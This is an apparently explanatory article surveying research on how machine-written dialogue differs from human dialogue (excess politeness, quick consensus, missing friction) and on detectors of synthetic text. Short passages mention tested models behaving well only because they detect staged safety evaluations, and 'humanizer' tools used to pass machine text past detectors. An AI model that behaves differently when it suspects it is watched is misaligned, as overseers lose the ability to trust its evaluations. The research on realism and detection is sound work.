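# Detecting and Removing Synthetic Cues in Machine-Generated Dialogue

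## What synthetic cues are and why people remove them

A synthetic cue is a feature of a text that suggests a machine wrote it rather than a person. Conversations written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain many such cues. Several groups of people now edit these cues out, often with a second model, for reasons that range from protecting the privacy of office meetings to cheating.

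This invented meeting contains some of the most common cues. Dana, who runs a software project, proposes delaying the launch by two weeks. "That's a great point, Dana, thank you for raising it," says Tom, the lead engineer. "Two more weeks would let us test properly." Priya, from sales, says she appreciates both perspectives, fully supports the new date, and will tell the customers today. Dana thanks everyone for a productive discussion and sums up the decision.

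This conversation could happen, but it is too smooth. Priya has presumably promised customers the old date, yet she gives it up without asking any questions. Tom praises the proposal before he has said anything about it. Nobody misunderstands anyone, and every topic is resolved. A real person in Priya's position might well have agreed in the end, but probably after some complaining.

People are also polite and agree with each other, so a cue is a matter of frequency, and one turn proves little. For example, in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle, with a model-driven agent standing in for each participant and starting from that participant's own first answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans ended up unanimous 51.1% of the time. The agents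 did so 85.2% of the time, or 95.6% in the model's reasoning mode.

If a reader thinks a transcript is equally likely to come from people or from the 85.2% agents, a unanimous ending raises the chance of agents from 50% to only about 63%. A divided ending is stronger evidence, since it lowers that chance to about 23%. Five independent cues, each as strong as the unanimous ending, would together give odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of agents. Real cues are not independent, though (a speaker who thanks everybody will probably agree with everybody), so the true odds would be lower. The human baseline is also uncertain. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the human rate of consensus in Shao's data ranges from 24% to 57% depending on the scoring rule.

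### Surface cues and discourse cues

Surface cues are in the wording, such as stock phrases and a lack of typos or hesitations. Discourse cues are in how the conversation unfolds, such as quick agreement, a tidy ending and no dropped topics. People who build synthetic meetings complain of both. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (Kirstein, Khan and colleagues, 2025) mentions uniformly polite turns and unrealistic consensus, while *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) mentions clean narrative arcs, perfect turn-taking and few dropped threads. Uniform politeness has features of both kinds, because each polite phrase is a matter of wording but the uniformity is noticeable only over several turns.

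Some discourse cues can be seen only across several turns. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares real and synthetic counselling dialogues and finds that the synthetic counsellors rely mostly on their two most frequent strategies. They rarely make small talk or disclose anything about themselves, and what they do depends less on the patient's emotions.

The distinction matters for editing because an editor can add an "um" to Tom's line and a typo to Priya's without fixing the real oddity, which is that Priya has no objection. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for judging simulated chatbot users, similarly separates surface form (length, vocabulary, errors) from what users are trying to get done and how they react to the replies.

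### Why models write this way

The usual explanation is training. A language model first learns to predict many kinds of text, much of it written by people. Developers then train this base model to be a helpful assistant, rewarding complete answers, good manners and persistence until the task is done. When somebody asks the finished model to play Priya, it keeps behaving like an assistant.

Most of the evidence comes from user simulators, language models that play the human side of a conversation. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) call it "assistant bias" when these simulators keep cooperating and pursuing the goal where real users would get frustrated or leave. Following earlier work, they attribute this bias to training for human preference and goal completion. They had a model reflect on 720 real chatbot dialogues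 twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and computed the average difference between its internal activations in the two roles. Adding that difference to the model's activations as it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual, and raised the share of dialogues it would have broken off early from 48% to 67%. Even at the best setting, however, the model stopped at the same turn as the real user in only 5.9% of dialogues.

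That experiment shows that the bias is inside the model, but not where it came from. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the user's side of real chats and found that a base model made a better starting point than a model already trained as an assistant. Among ordinary assistants, the better ones were worse at simulating users. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that base models also imitated people's social media replies better than their instruction-tuned versions did. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that assistant training causes the bias, although nobody has yet shown which part of the training is responsible.

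The obvious remedy, asking the model to avoid synthetic cues, is rather unreliable. For *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), twelve people wrote 50 prompts asking models to reply as a human user would. Fourteen tried to override the models' polite, flowery or long-winded habits, some with jarring language or instructions to ignore ethics training. One of those fourteen produced the least human-like replies overall.

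### Who removes the cues

Developers train and test note-taking software on meeting corpora, which are collections of transcripts. Because real meetings are private, companies rarely release them, and publishers of transcripts often have to redact names. The FAME and OSynth corpora therefore use meetings written by models.

Social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for human participants in group discussions and on social media. If the simulated groups agree too readily, a researcher who uses them to estimate how often people reach consensus will get the wrong figure. Researchers usually check the text by asking human judges whether it sounds human. Pagan and colleagues consider this a weak test, because people routinely overlook subtle differences in language and emotion.

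When developers test an AI agent on simulated customers who explain everything clearly and never lose patience, the agent looks better than it is. Naous and colleagues replaced a prompted GPT-4o in the user's role with their own, more realistic user model, and the assistant's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Some developers also train assistants with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects how well the assistant works with real people.

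Safety evaluators stage conversations to find out whether a model misbehaves, but a model that detects the staging may behave well only because it is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore uses a judge to compare the staged transcripts with real ones, and also scans the staged ones for remarks by the tested model that it may be in a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies both kinds of check to Petri, a tool in which one model audits another.

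Finally, some people, including students, want to pass machine text off as human. They can buy a humanizer, a tool that rewrites text so that detection software classifies it as human. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes monthly public leaderboards that compare 11 to 14 of these tools. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine rewrites after humanizing.

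### Two kinds of detector

The word "detector" has two meanings. A cue detector is a person, program or model that points out which parts of a text seem synthetic, and why. Given Dana's meeting, it might reply that Priya gives up the launch date too easily and suggest that she first ask who will tell the customers. Kirstein and colleagues built theirs by prompting a model to describe each unrealistic element, explain what is wrong with it and propose an improvement. They then used a second prompt to give this feedback to an editing model. In a detector-revision loop like this one, a cue detector criticises a text and an editing model rewrites it, once or repeatedly.

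A provenance detector scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, usually without an explanation. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on labelled examples. For Dana's meeting, the output might be only 0.93. An editor can't tell from that number what to change, but a patient editor can keep rewriting until the score drops.

A model that is good at telling human text from machine text may not be good at criticizing it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people and GPT-5 pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a human and one by GPT-5, and asked which was which and why. GPT-5 chose far more accurately than people did, but its stated reasons only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People had a comparatively better idea of what had guided theirs.

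Provenance detectors are easy to grade. Suppose a detector gives five human texts the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and five synthetic texts the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The user chooses a threshold, say 0.55, and counts any text that scores above it as synthetic. Three of the five synthetic texts score above 0.55, so the true-positive rate, the share of synthetic texts correctly called synthetic, is 60%. One of the five human texts also scores above 0.55, so the false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly called synthetic, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but it also reduces the true-positive rate to 20%.

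A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random synthetic text as more synthetic than a random human one. The ten texts form 25 pairs of one human and one synthetic text, and the synthetic text scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. A perfect detector would score 1, and chance is 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank human texts as more synthetic than synthetic ones.

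A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly when few false positives are allowed. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% because falsely accusing someone of using AI can do real harm. On human texts that a language model had rewritten, the detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 but caught only 30.8% of the rewrites at that rate.

All these numbers also depend on the human texts used for comparison. If the synthetic meetings are long and the human ones short, a detector can succeed by measuring length. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that line breaks alone distinguish human from machine text in parts of some scientific test sets. The remedy is to use matched human controls, which have the same content, length and format as the synthetic texts. Perfect matches are hard to get for conversation because two meetings don't have the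 same content unless one is copied from the other.

### Three goals

People who remove synthetic cues may want to keep readers from telling the text apart from human text, to match the statistics of human text, or to make the simulated speakers behave as people would. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee the others.

Readers can miss detectable differences between human and machine text. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a "failure of encoding", where the text no longer contains information about its source, from a "failure of readout", where the information is there and the reader misses it. On d′, a measure of discrimination on which 0 is chance, their human judges scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. A simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation told the same two sources apart with 92.5% accuracy. Different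 statistical measures can also give conflicting results. Pagan and colleagues found that some of the models that were hardest for a classifier to catch were among the furthest from human writing in topic and emotion.

Behaviour is harder still, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) shows that good averages can conceal bad behaviour. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, along with records of who had paid. At chosen points, a simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it was free to lose interest cut its average error to a fifth of its earlier level, but mostly by making the simulated messages less keen for customers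 who went on to buy. The gap between its errors on buyers and on non-buyers hardly changed.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) similarly reports that simulated courtroom witnesses generally behaved plausibly, but their testimony as a whole was smoother than real testimony. It concludes that "behavioral realism is not a single property".

Which goal matters depends on the use. A simulated customer who writes flawless prose would fool no reader, but could still be a good test for a sales agent if it walks away at the right moment. A student with a humanized essay only needs to get it past the teacher and the detection software. Safety evaluators perhaps have the hardest case, because they must hide synthetic cues from the model under test, and models may be much better than people at detecting them.

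## How simulated conversation differs from human conversation

Politeness is the easiest synthetic cue to count, because a program can search each turn for words such as "please" and "sorry". Researchers have also counted disagreements, interruptions and dodged questions, and tracked how fast groups of simulated speakers come to agree. By most of these measures, simulated conversation is smoother than human conversation. Prompting and fine-tuning can change the results a great deal, but they often overshoot, or correct one cue while worsening another.

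### Politeness

Two of the largest comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. Another language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with human ones on 18 of the retail tasks. The researchers recruited about 40 people for nearly every group. The groups covered three age bands and two dialects in the United States, plus young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the simulated customers.

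Simulated and human customers wrote messages of about the same length, but 39.2% of simulated turns contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of human turns. Simulated customers also asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for human customers. The simulated customers' politeness seems to have made the agent more polite too. The agent was the same model in both conditions, but it used politeness markers in 52.0% of its turns with simulated customers and 41.1% with humans.

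Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators. They counted 15.3% of human turns as polite and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also hedged twice as often as people (14.6% of turns against 7.3%) and almost never sent a short message (1.0% against 29.0%). When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain that the agent was being ridiculous, while simulators more often tried another approach, such as offering a different email address. The politeness rates differ from those in *Lost in Simulation*, probably because the tasks, participants and word lists differ, but in both studies GPT-4o was polite two to three times as often as people.

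People who pretend to return a keyboard have no money at stake, so they may be calmer than real customers. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. Models received a user's profile, past behaviour and current situation, and predicted what the user would do or write next. In customer-service chats, the models scored higher than the real users on all five stylistic features compared: politeness markers, hedging, avoiding blame, controlling emotion and saving face. The models typically wrote phrases like "could you" and "may I ask". The real customers wrote "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", and often sounded very angry, which the models seldom did.

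The models also made users too similar to each other. Chen and colleagues described each user by the rates of 19 actions, such as liking or sharing a video. Among real users, one person's rates varied over time about 0.29 times as much as rates varied between people. Among simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so two simulated people differed little more than one simulated person did from one period to another. These data cover clicks rather than conversations, but if the same holds for manners, a set of simulated customers could match the human average for politeness and still include nobody who is very rude.

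Counting polite words also misses differences in the kind of politeness. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and shows of interest, from negative politeness, which minimises imposition through hedges and indirect requests. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) studied both in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, using short scenarios in which somebody gives a talk or performs a song and asks an acquaintance what they thought. Each scenario states how much the acquaintance liked it, from zero to three hearts, and usually whether the acquaintance wants to be accurate, kind or both. The 156 human participants and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote 1,248 replies in total.

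Both people and models used more positive politeness as the number of hearts rose. People used less negative politeness when they had good news to give, but the models kept using it. In an invented example, a person who loved Bob's talk might say "Bob, that was awesome!", while a model might call it excellent and add that Bob could perhaps consider a slightly shorter introduction. The overall difference in strategies was small but statistically significant (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.023, where 0 means identical distributions). Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. An editor who deletes every "please" and "thank you" can bring the count of politeness markers down to the human level and still leave the unnecessary hedging in place.

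Telling a simulator to be less polite has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use politeness markers at most once or twice per conversation. They did not report how polite it then was, but they measured calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people across six levels of task difficulty. The error fell by 4.9 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans. It rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English, for whom the simulator had been most accurate, and by 1.0 for Nigerians. It is hard to know how much of this came from politeness, because the researchers rated task difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level under the new prompt. With only five runs per task, chance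 alone could have moved some of them.

Zhou and colleagues tried a broader prompt, a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. They judged it with an index from 0 to 100 that combines the customers' style and behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings customers give the agent. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. On 50 tasks, the persona prompt made some features more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhao and Hawkins also tried personas, varying the speaker's race, gender, city and occupation, though only in a multiple-choice version of their task. The correlation between GPT-4o's choices and people's rose from 0.75 to 0.76.

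Fine-tuning did no better on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. On the part covering politeness, length and other aspects of style, they scored 30 to 38, about the same as GPT-4o's 31.5 and far below the 87.4 for people. One of them, UserLM-8b, hedged too little instead of too much, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Naous and colleagues had more success when they trained a model on the user's side of real chats, but those users were not following a page of instructions about an order. Three of the four models tested on τ-bench also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble following the instructions at all.

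Most of these measurements come from models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may do better or worse. More capable models are not necessarily more realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared their index with the models' rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A higher ranking reliably went with more realistic simulated customers only among OpenAI's GPT models.

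### Disagreement and friction

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) placed eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families in simulated chatrooms and gave each speaker a social role, such as teacher or engineer. They compared about 179,000 of the resulting messages with about 320,000 from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of conversations between paid volunteers. The simulated speakers used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and their tone was more positive.

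Simulated speakers also stuck to the subject more closely. Bian and colleagues represented each message as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and found that consecutive messages were closer in meaning in the simulated chats than in the human ones. Keywords from the first seven turns also kept more of their importance throughout the simulated conversations. In one example, a speaker mentions a park in the first turn, and everybody then talks about picnics and relaxing there. The effect was stronger in larger groups. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tone grew steadily more positive as the chatroom grew from 5 participants to 32, and different speakers' messages became more alike from 4 participants upward.

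Replacing the model-written roles in the prompt with personas written by people made different speakers less alike, but each speaker usually repeated themselves more. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and o3's tone did not differ significantly from that of TopicalChat. Bian and colleagues suggest that simulated people may be too agreeable because of the data developers use to train assistants. In two large collections of rated answers, the answers people preferred were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt than the ones they rejected. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

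Counting negations is a crude way to find conflict, because "no problem" contains a negation and an evasive answer may not. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCoEval, a framework for directly detecting ten things speakers do when a conversation is not going smoothly. Five are inconsistent: contradicting oneself, stating false facts, misunderstanding others, padding and repetition. Five are uncollaborative: persistent disagreement, interruption, wandering off topic, answering evasively and leaving one's intention unclear.

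The researchers took 300 excerpts from real business, academic and government meetings and debates. A model received a summary of the conversation so far and the last 30 turns, and wrote the next 30. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored both this continuation and the real one from 1 to 10 for consistency and for collaborativeness, and marked every turn that showed one of the ten behaviours. The human continuations scored only 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, so a simulation that scores 10 imitates human conversation poorly.

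Kamoi and colleagues varied two things. One was the method: a plain prompt to write a human-like conversation, a guided prompt that listed the ten behaviours and asked for them at the rate seen in the preceding turns, or fine-tuning on 1,450 human excerpts. The other was how many turns the model wrote each time it was called. These are the scores for GPT-4.1:

| Method | Turns per call | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
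|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | – | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Plain prompt | 1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Plain prompt | 5 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Plain prompt | 30 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Guided prompt | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Guided prompt | 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Guided prompt | 30 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 30 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote conversations that were far too smooth. So did GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, which scored between 9.2 and 9.9. The guided prompt had almost no effect when the model wrote all 30 turns at once, but it made the conversations chaotic when the model wrote one turn at a time. Claude Opus 4 overcorrected in the same way, scoring 1.5 and 1.4. Perhaps a model that reads a list of ten faults just before writing a single turn tends to include one of them in that turn.

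With the guided prompt and one turn per call, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 and 4.5, much closer to the human scores. But when the researchers read its conversations, they found misunderstandings throughout. In one academic meeting, students keep asking a professor whether they should adjust a set of probabilities, and the professor keeps telling them no.

Fine-tuning matched the human scores almost exactly, which makes it look like the solution until one counts the individual behaviours. These are the average numbers of turns showing each behaviour in a 30-turn continuation, with GPT-4.1 writing one turn per call:

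| Behaviour | Human | Plain prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Padding | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| False statement | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
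| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The fine-tuned model recovered some of the friction of human conversation. Its speakers evade questions, interrupt and misunderstand each other, though less often than people do. But they repeat themselves five times as often as people, and in one business meeting they mostly tell each other "Exactly" and "That's right". The repetition probably lowered the overall scores to the human level, hiding that other kinds of friction were still too rare. A setting that penalises words the model has recently used reduced the repetition only somewhat.

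With the plain prompt, writing one turn at a time brought GPT-4.1's scores somewhat closer to the human ones than writing 30 at once did, but more than four-fifths of the faults in those conversations were padding or repetition, and six of the ten behaviours were missing. Writing turn by turn is also more expensive, because the model has to process the whole conversation again for each turn. The researchers estimate that a 30-turn continuation takes about 120,000 input tokens turn by turn and about 4,000 in a single call. A company that needs thousands of simulated meetings therefore has a good reason to use single calls, which are cheaper and produce smoother conversations.

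Simulated conversation is generally smoother than human conversation, but GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt produced more persistent disagreement than people did. All of the excess came from one collection of formal debates, in which the simulated speakers persisted in disagreeing 1.40 times per continuation, compared with 0.34 times for the human debaters. The model may produce too much disagreement when the setting calls for an argument.

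The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because o4-mini's counts differ from those of human annotators. In a check of 1,080 turns, five annotators found on average 33.4 interruptions and 9.8 cases of unclear intent, while o4-mini found 12 interruptions and 42 cases of unclear intent. It therefore probably overestimates how often people are unclear and underestimates how often they interrupt. This matters less for the comparison with the plain prompt, under which both behaviours disappeared completely.

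The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on 25 real conversations, in which GPT-4.1 played the human user of a chatbot. Real users disagreed persistently 0.92 times per continuation and misunderstood something 0.48 times, compared with 0.20 and zero for the simulated users. The simulated users again repeated themselves more often.

### Converging on one opinion

Agreement can also build gradually, so researchers measure it over several rounds of discussion. The simplest method is to record whether everyone gives the same answer at the end, as Shao did with the logic puzzle. This misses partial agreement, because a group that has moved from four opinions to two counts the same as one that still has four.

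If opinions are ratings on a scale, their spread gives a finer measure of convergence. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 5, and their initial ratings are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, is 1.58. After a discussion, their ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the standard deviation is 0.71. The change of −0.87 measures how much the group has converged, even though it has not reached a consensus.

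*DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that replays real four-person discussions with role-playing agents, applies this measure to the opinions participants post publicly and those they state in private. In 20 groups whose opinions human annotators had labelled, the spread of public opinions fell by 0.12 among people and by 0.24 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference was larger in private, where the spread fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among agents. Because the agents' stated private opinions also converged, their public agreement does not seem to have been mere politeness.

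When opinions are expressed as text rather than numbers, researchers can compare their meaning. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B held 362 debates under a neutral moderator, with no instruction to agree. The similarity of their final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, and the range of their arguments narrowed during the debates. These similarity scores are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison, because two people who disagree about the same law will also use many of the same words.

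How fast a group converges and which opinion it settles on are separate questions. In the DeGroot model, a classic mathematical model of opinion, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. Suppose two people start with opinions of 0.8 and −0.2, and each gives three-quarters of the weight to their own opinion and one-quarter to the other's. After one round they hold 0.55 and 0.05, so the gap has halved from 1 to 0.5. It halves again every round, and both opinions converge to 0.3, the average of the starting opinions. In a larger network, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights (here 0.5) determines how fast the gap closes, and the final opinion is an average in which well-connected people count for more.

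*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on language-model agents, using sentiment analysis to turn each message into an opinion score. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at about the rate the theory predicts. But the final opinion did not fit the theory, because it depended strongly on the topic and the language model's own bias, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. Two simulated people who start at 0.8 and −0.2 might therefore both end at 0.9 if the language model is biased toward that value.

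Simulated speakers may agree because they influence each other, or because they are all the same model and revert to the same view. Shao separated these explanations by hiding the agents' messages from each other. In chat mode, the share of groups that ended up unanimous fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of the agreement depended on the conversation. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91.0%, and all of the groups that still agreed had the correct answer. These agents had apparently solved the puzzle on their own and abandoned the wrong answers they were supposed to believe. But knowing the solution doesn't fully explain the agreement in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, mostly on a wrong answer.

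Reasoning models may sound more human than other models but agree even more readily. They were less positive than other models in Bian and colleagues' chatrooms. In Shao's study, 76.0% of groups in reasoning mode shared a belief by the second round, compared with 26.7% in chat mode. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable, but an editor who chose between the modes by tone alone could easily pick the wrong one.

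Prompts reduce the convergence somewhat. In Shao's experiment, an instruction to stay faithful to the assigned role lowered unanimity from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode and from 100% to 96.0% in reasoning mode. Reminding the agents of their original belief at every turn did not lower it further. In *DEBATE*, deleting the agents' initial opinion and first post from their memory roughly doubled the convergence of GPT-4o-mini. These results are compatible because an agent needs its initial opinion in memory to resist convergence, but repeating that opinion does not increase its resistance.

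Simulated agents do not always agree more than people do. Shao also replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. That discussion had no correct answer, but neither did those in *DEBATE*, so this alone may not explain the difference. The sample was only 20 students in five groups, so the result may also be due to chance.

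### What counts as normal

All these gaps depend on which humans the researchers chose. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, the share of turns that were polite ranged from 15.6% among speakers of Standard American English aged 18 to 34 to 24.0% among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over. The simulated customers were more polite than any group, at 39.2%. Their turns were 2.5 times as likely to be polite as the younger group's but only 1.6 times as likely as the older group's, so politeness is weaker evidence of simulation when the comparison is with the older group. A detector that used the younger group as its baseline would misclassify the older speakers as simulated more often than the younger ones.

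The setting matters even more than the speaker. Kamoi and colleagues' judge found 2.56 evasive answers per 30 turns in one collection of government committee meetings and 0.04 in another collection of government meetings. Unclear intent ranged from 0.38 to 4.22. A transcript in which everybody answers the question would therefore be suspicious in the first collection but not in the second. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reproduced some of this variation, giving 2.08 evasive answers in the first collection and 0.02 in the second. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 gave none anywhere.

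Researchers sometimes clean up the human conversations they use as a baseline. The transcripts of business and academic meetings in CoCoEval were full of fillers, repetitions and broken sentences, and Kamoi and colleagues had o4-mini clean them up before using them. The cleaned transcripts contain no interruptions, whereas one collection of debates has 1.80 per 30 turns. Some of that difference may be real, but the cleaning also removed many unfinished sentences, which are one of the main signs of an interruption. It probably removed some of the human speakers' repetition too. That can't account for all of the fine-tuned model's repetition, because the model was also far too repetitive in committee meetings, whose transcripts had not been cleaned (2.70 cases against 0.18).

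Finally, the people in these collections often had little reason to quarrel. In PersonaChat, paid strangers played assigned characters while getting to know each other, and the customers on τ-bench had lost no money. If real meetings and complaints contain more conflict, comparisons with these collections understate how unnatural simulated conversations are. Comparisons can also overstate it. Some of Bian and colleagues' chatrooms discussed set debate topics, which made consecutive messages more alike than other topics did, and their speakers took turns in a fixed order, so no one could interrupt.

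## Choosing a detector that can guide an editor

An editor revising a conversation needs to know which passages seem synthetic and what is wrong with them. Few detectors provide both. Word counts are easy to compute and act on, but they cover only the cues somebody thought to count. Trained classifiers and predictability scores detect more cues, but they usually return a single number. Language models and human readers can explain their verdicts, though not always correctly, and human readers cost far more than models.

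### Counting marker words

Counting the words on a list takes almost no compute and shows the editor exactly where each marker is. The list can include less obvious items, such as order numbers and other identifiers. Zhou and colleagues counted these and found that UserLM-8b used an average of 4.8 per turn, nearly twice as many as people did. Speech acts such as requests and apologies are harder to count because a request can take the form of a question, as in "Could you check my order?", so a trained classifier or a language model has to label them.

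Counts also show how weak evidence adds up. At the politeness rates in Seshadri and colleagues' data (39.2% of simulated turns, 19.9% of human ones), a marked turn is 39.2 / 19.9 = 1.97 times as likely to come from a simulated customer. If both sources seemed equally likely beforehand, one marked turn gives odds of about 2 to 1 for synthetic. An unmarked turn points the other way, by a factor of 60.8 / 80.1 = 0.759. For a speaker with 8 marked turns in 20, the odds are

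1.97⁸ × 0.759¹² ≈ 227 × 0.0366 ≈ 8.3,

or about 8 to 1 for synthetic. Leaving out the 12 unmarked turns would give 227 to 1, which is far too confident. With only 4 marked turns in 20, the odds would be about 5.5 to 1 for a human.

This multiplication assumes that the turns are independent, but some people are consistently more polite than others. Suppose a third of people use a politeness marker in 40% of their turns and everyone else uses one in 10%. The human average is still 20%, but a third of people are as polite as the simulator, so the odds for 8 marked turns in 20 fall to about 3 to 1. A longer conversation with the same share of marked turns would hardly raise the odds, because the extra turns don't help distinguish the simulator from a polite person.

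Detectors can depend on each other in the same way. If two detectors both react to formal prose, they will both misjudge a formal letter written by a person, so their agreement is little evidence that a machine wrote it. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method from educational testing, treating detectors as pupils and texts as exam questions. It estimates from past results which texts many detectors get wrong, and allows for such shared errors when combining verdicts on a new text. On a benchmark of 32,000 texts, this raised the mean AUROC from 0.600 for one detector alone to 0.664. But on texts unlike those it had learned from, the combination did worse than the single detector (0.889 against 0.922).

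Some counts need no word list. One in *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied simulated users' vocabulary is by dividing the number of different words in every 50-word stretch by 50 and averaging the results. The paper reports each score as a distance from the human average, so a simulator can score too high or too low. In one collection of clarifying questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had a more varied vocabulary than people, while in another, every model's vocabulary was less varied. Telling an editor to vary the wording would therefore help in the second collection but move those two models further from the human average in the first.

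### The computational Turing test

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what separates human from synthetic text, so nobody has to list the cues in advance. Pagan and colleagues based their computational Turing test on one. They took 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of a politics forum on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open-weight models, most of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote one-sentence replies to the same kinds of posts. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, and tested it on replies left out of the training data.

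BERT's accuracy shows how detectable the replies are but not why, so Pagan and colleagues added two tools whose results people can interpret. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to find which features mattered most, including word length, emoji, sentiment and toxicity. They used Empath, a dictionary-based program, to compare the texts on 194 topics and emotions. They also measured how close in meaning each machine reply was to what the real user had written.

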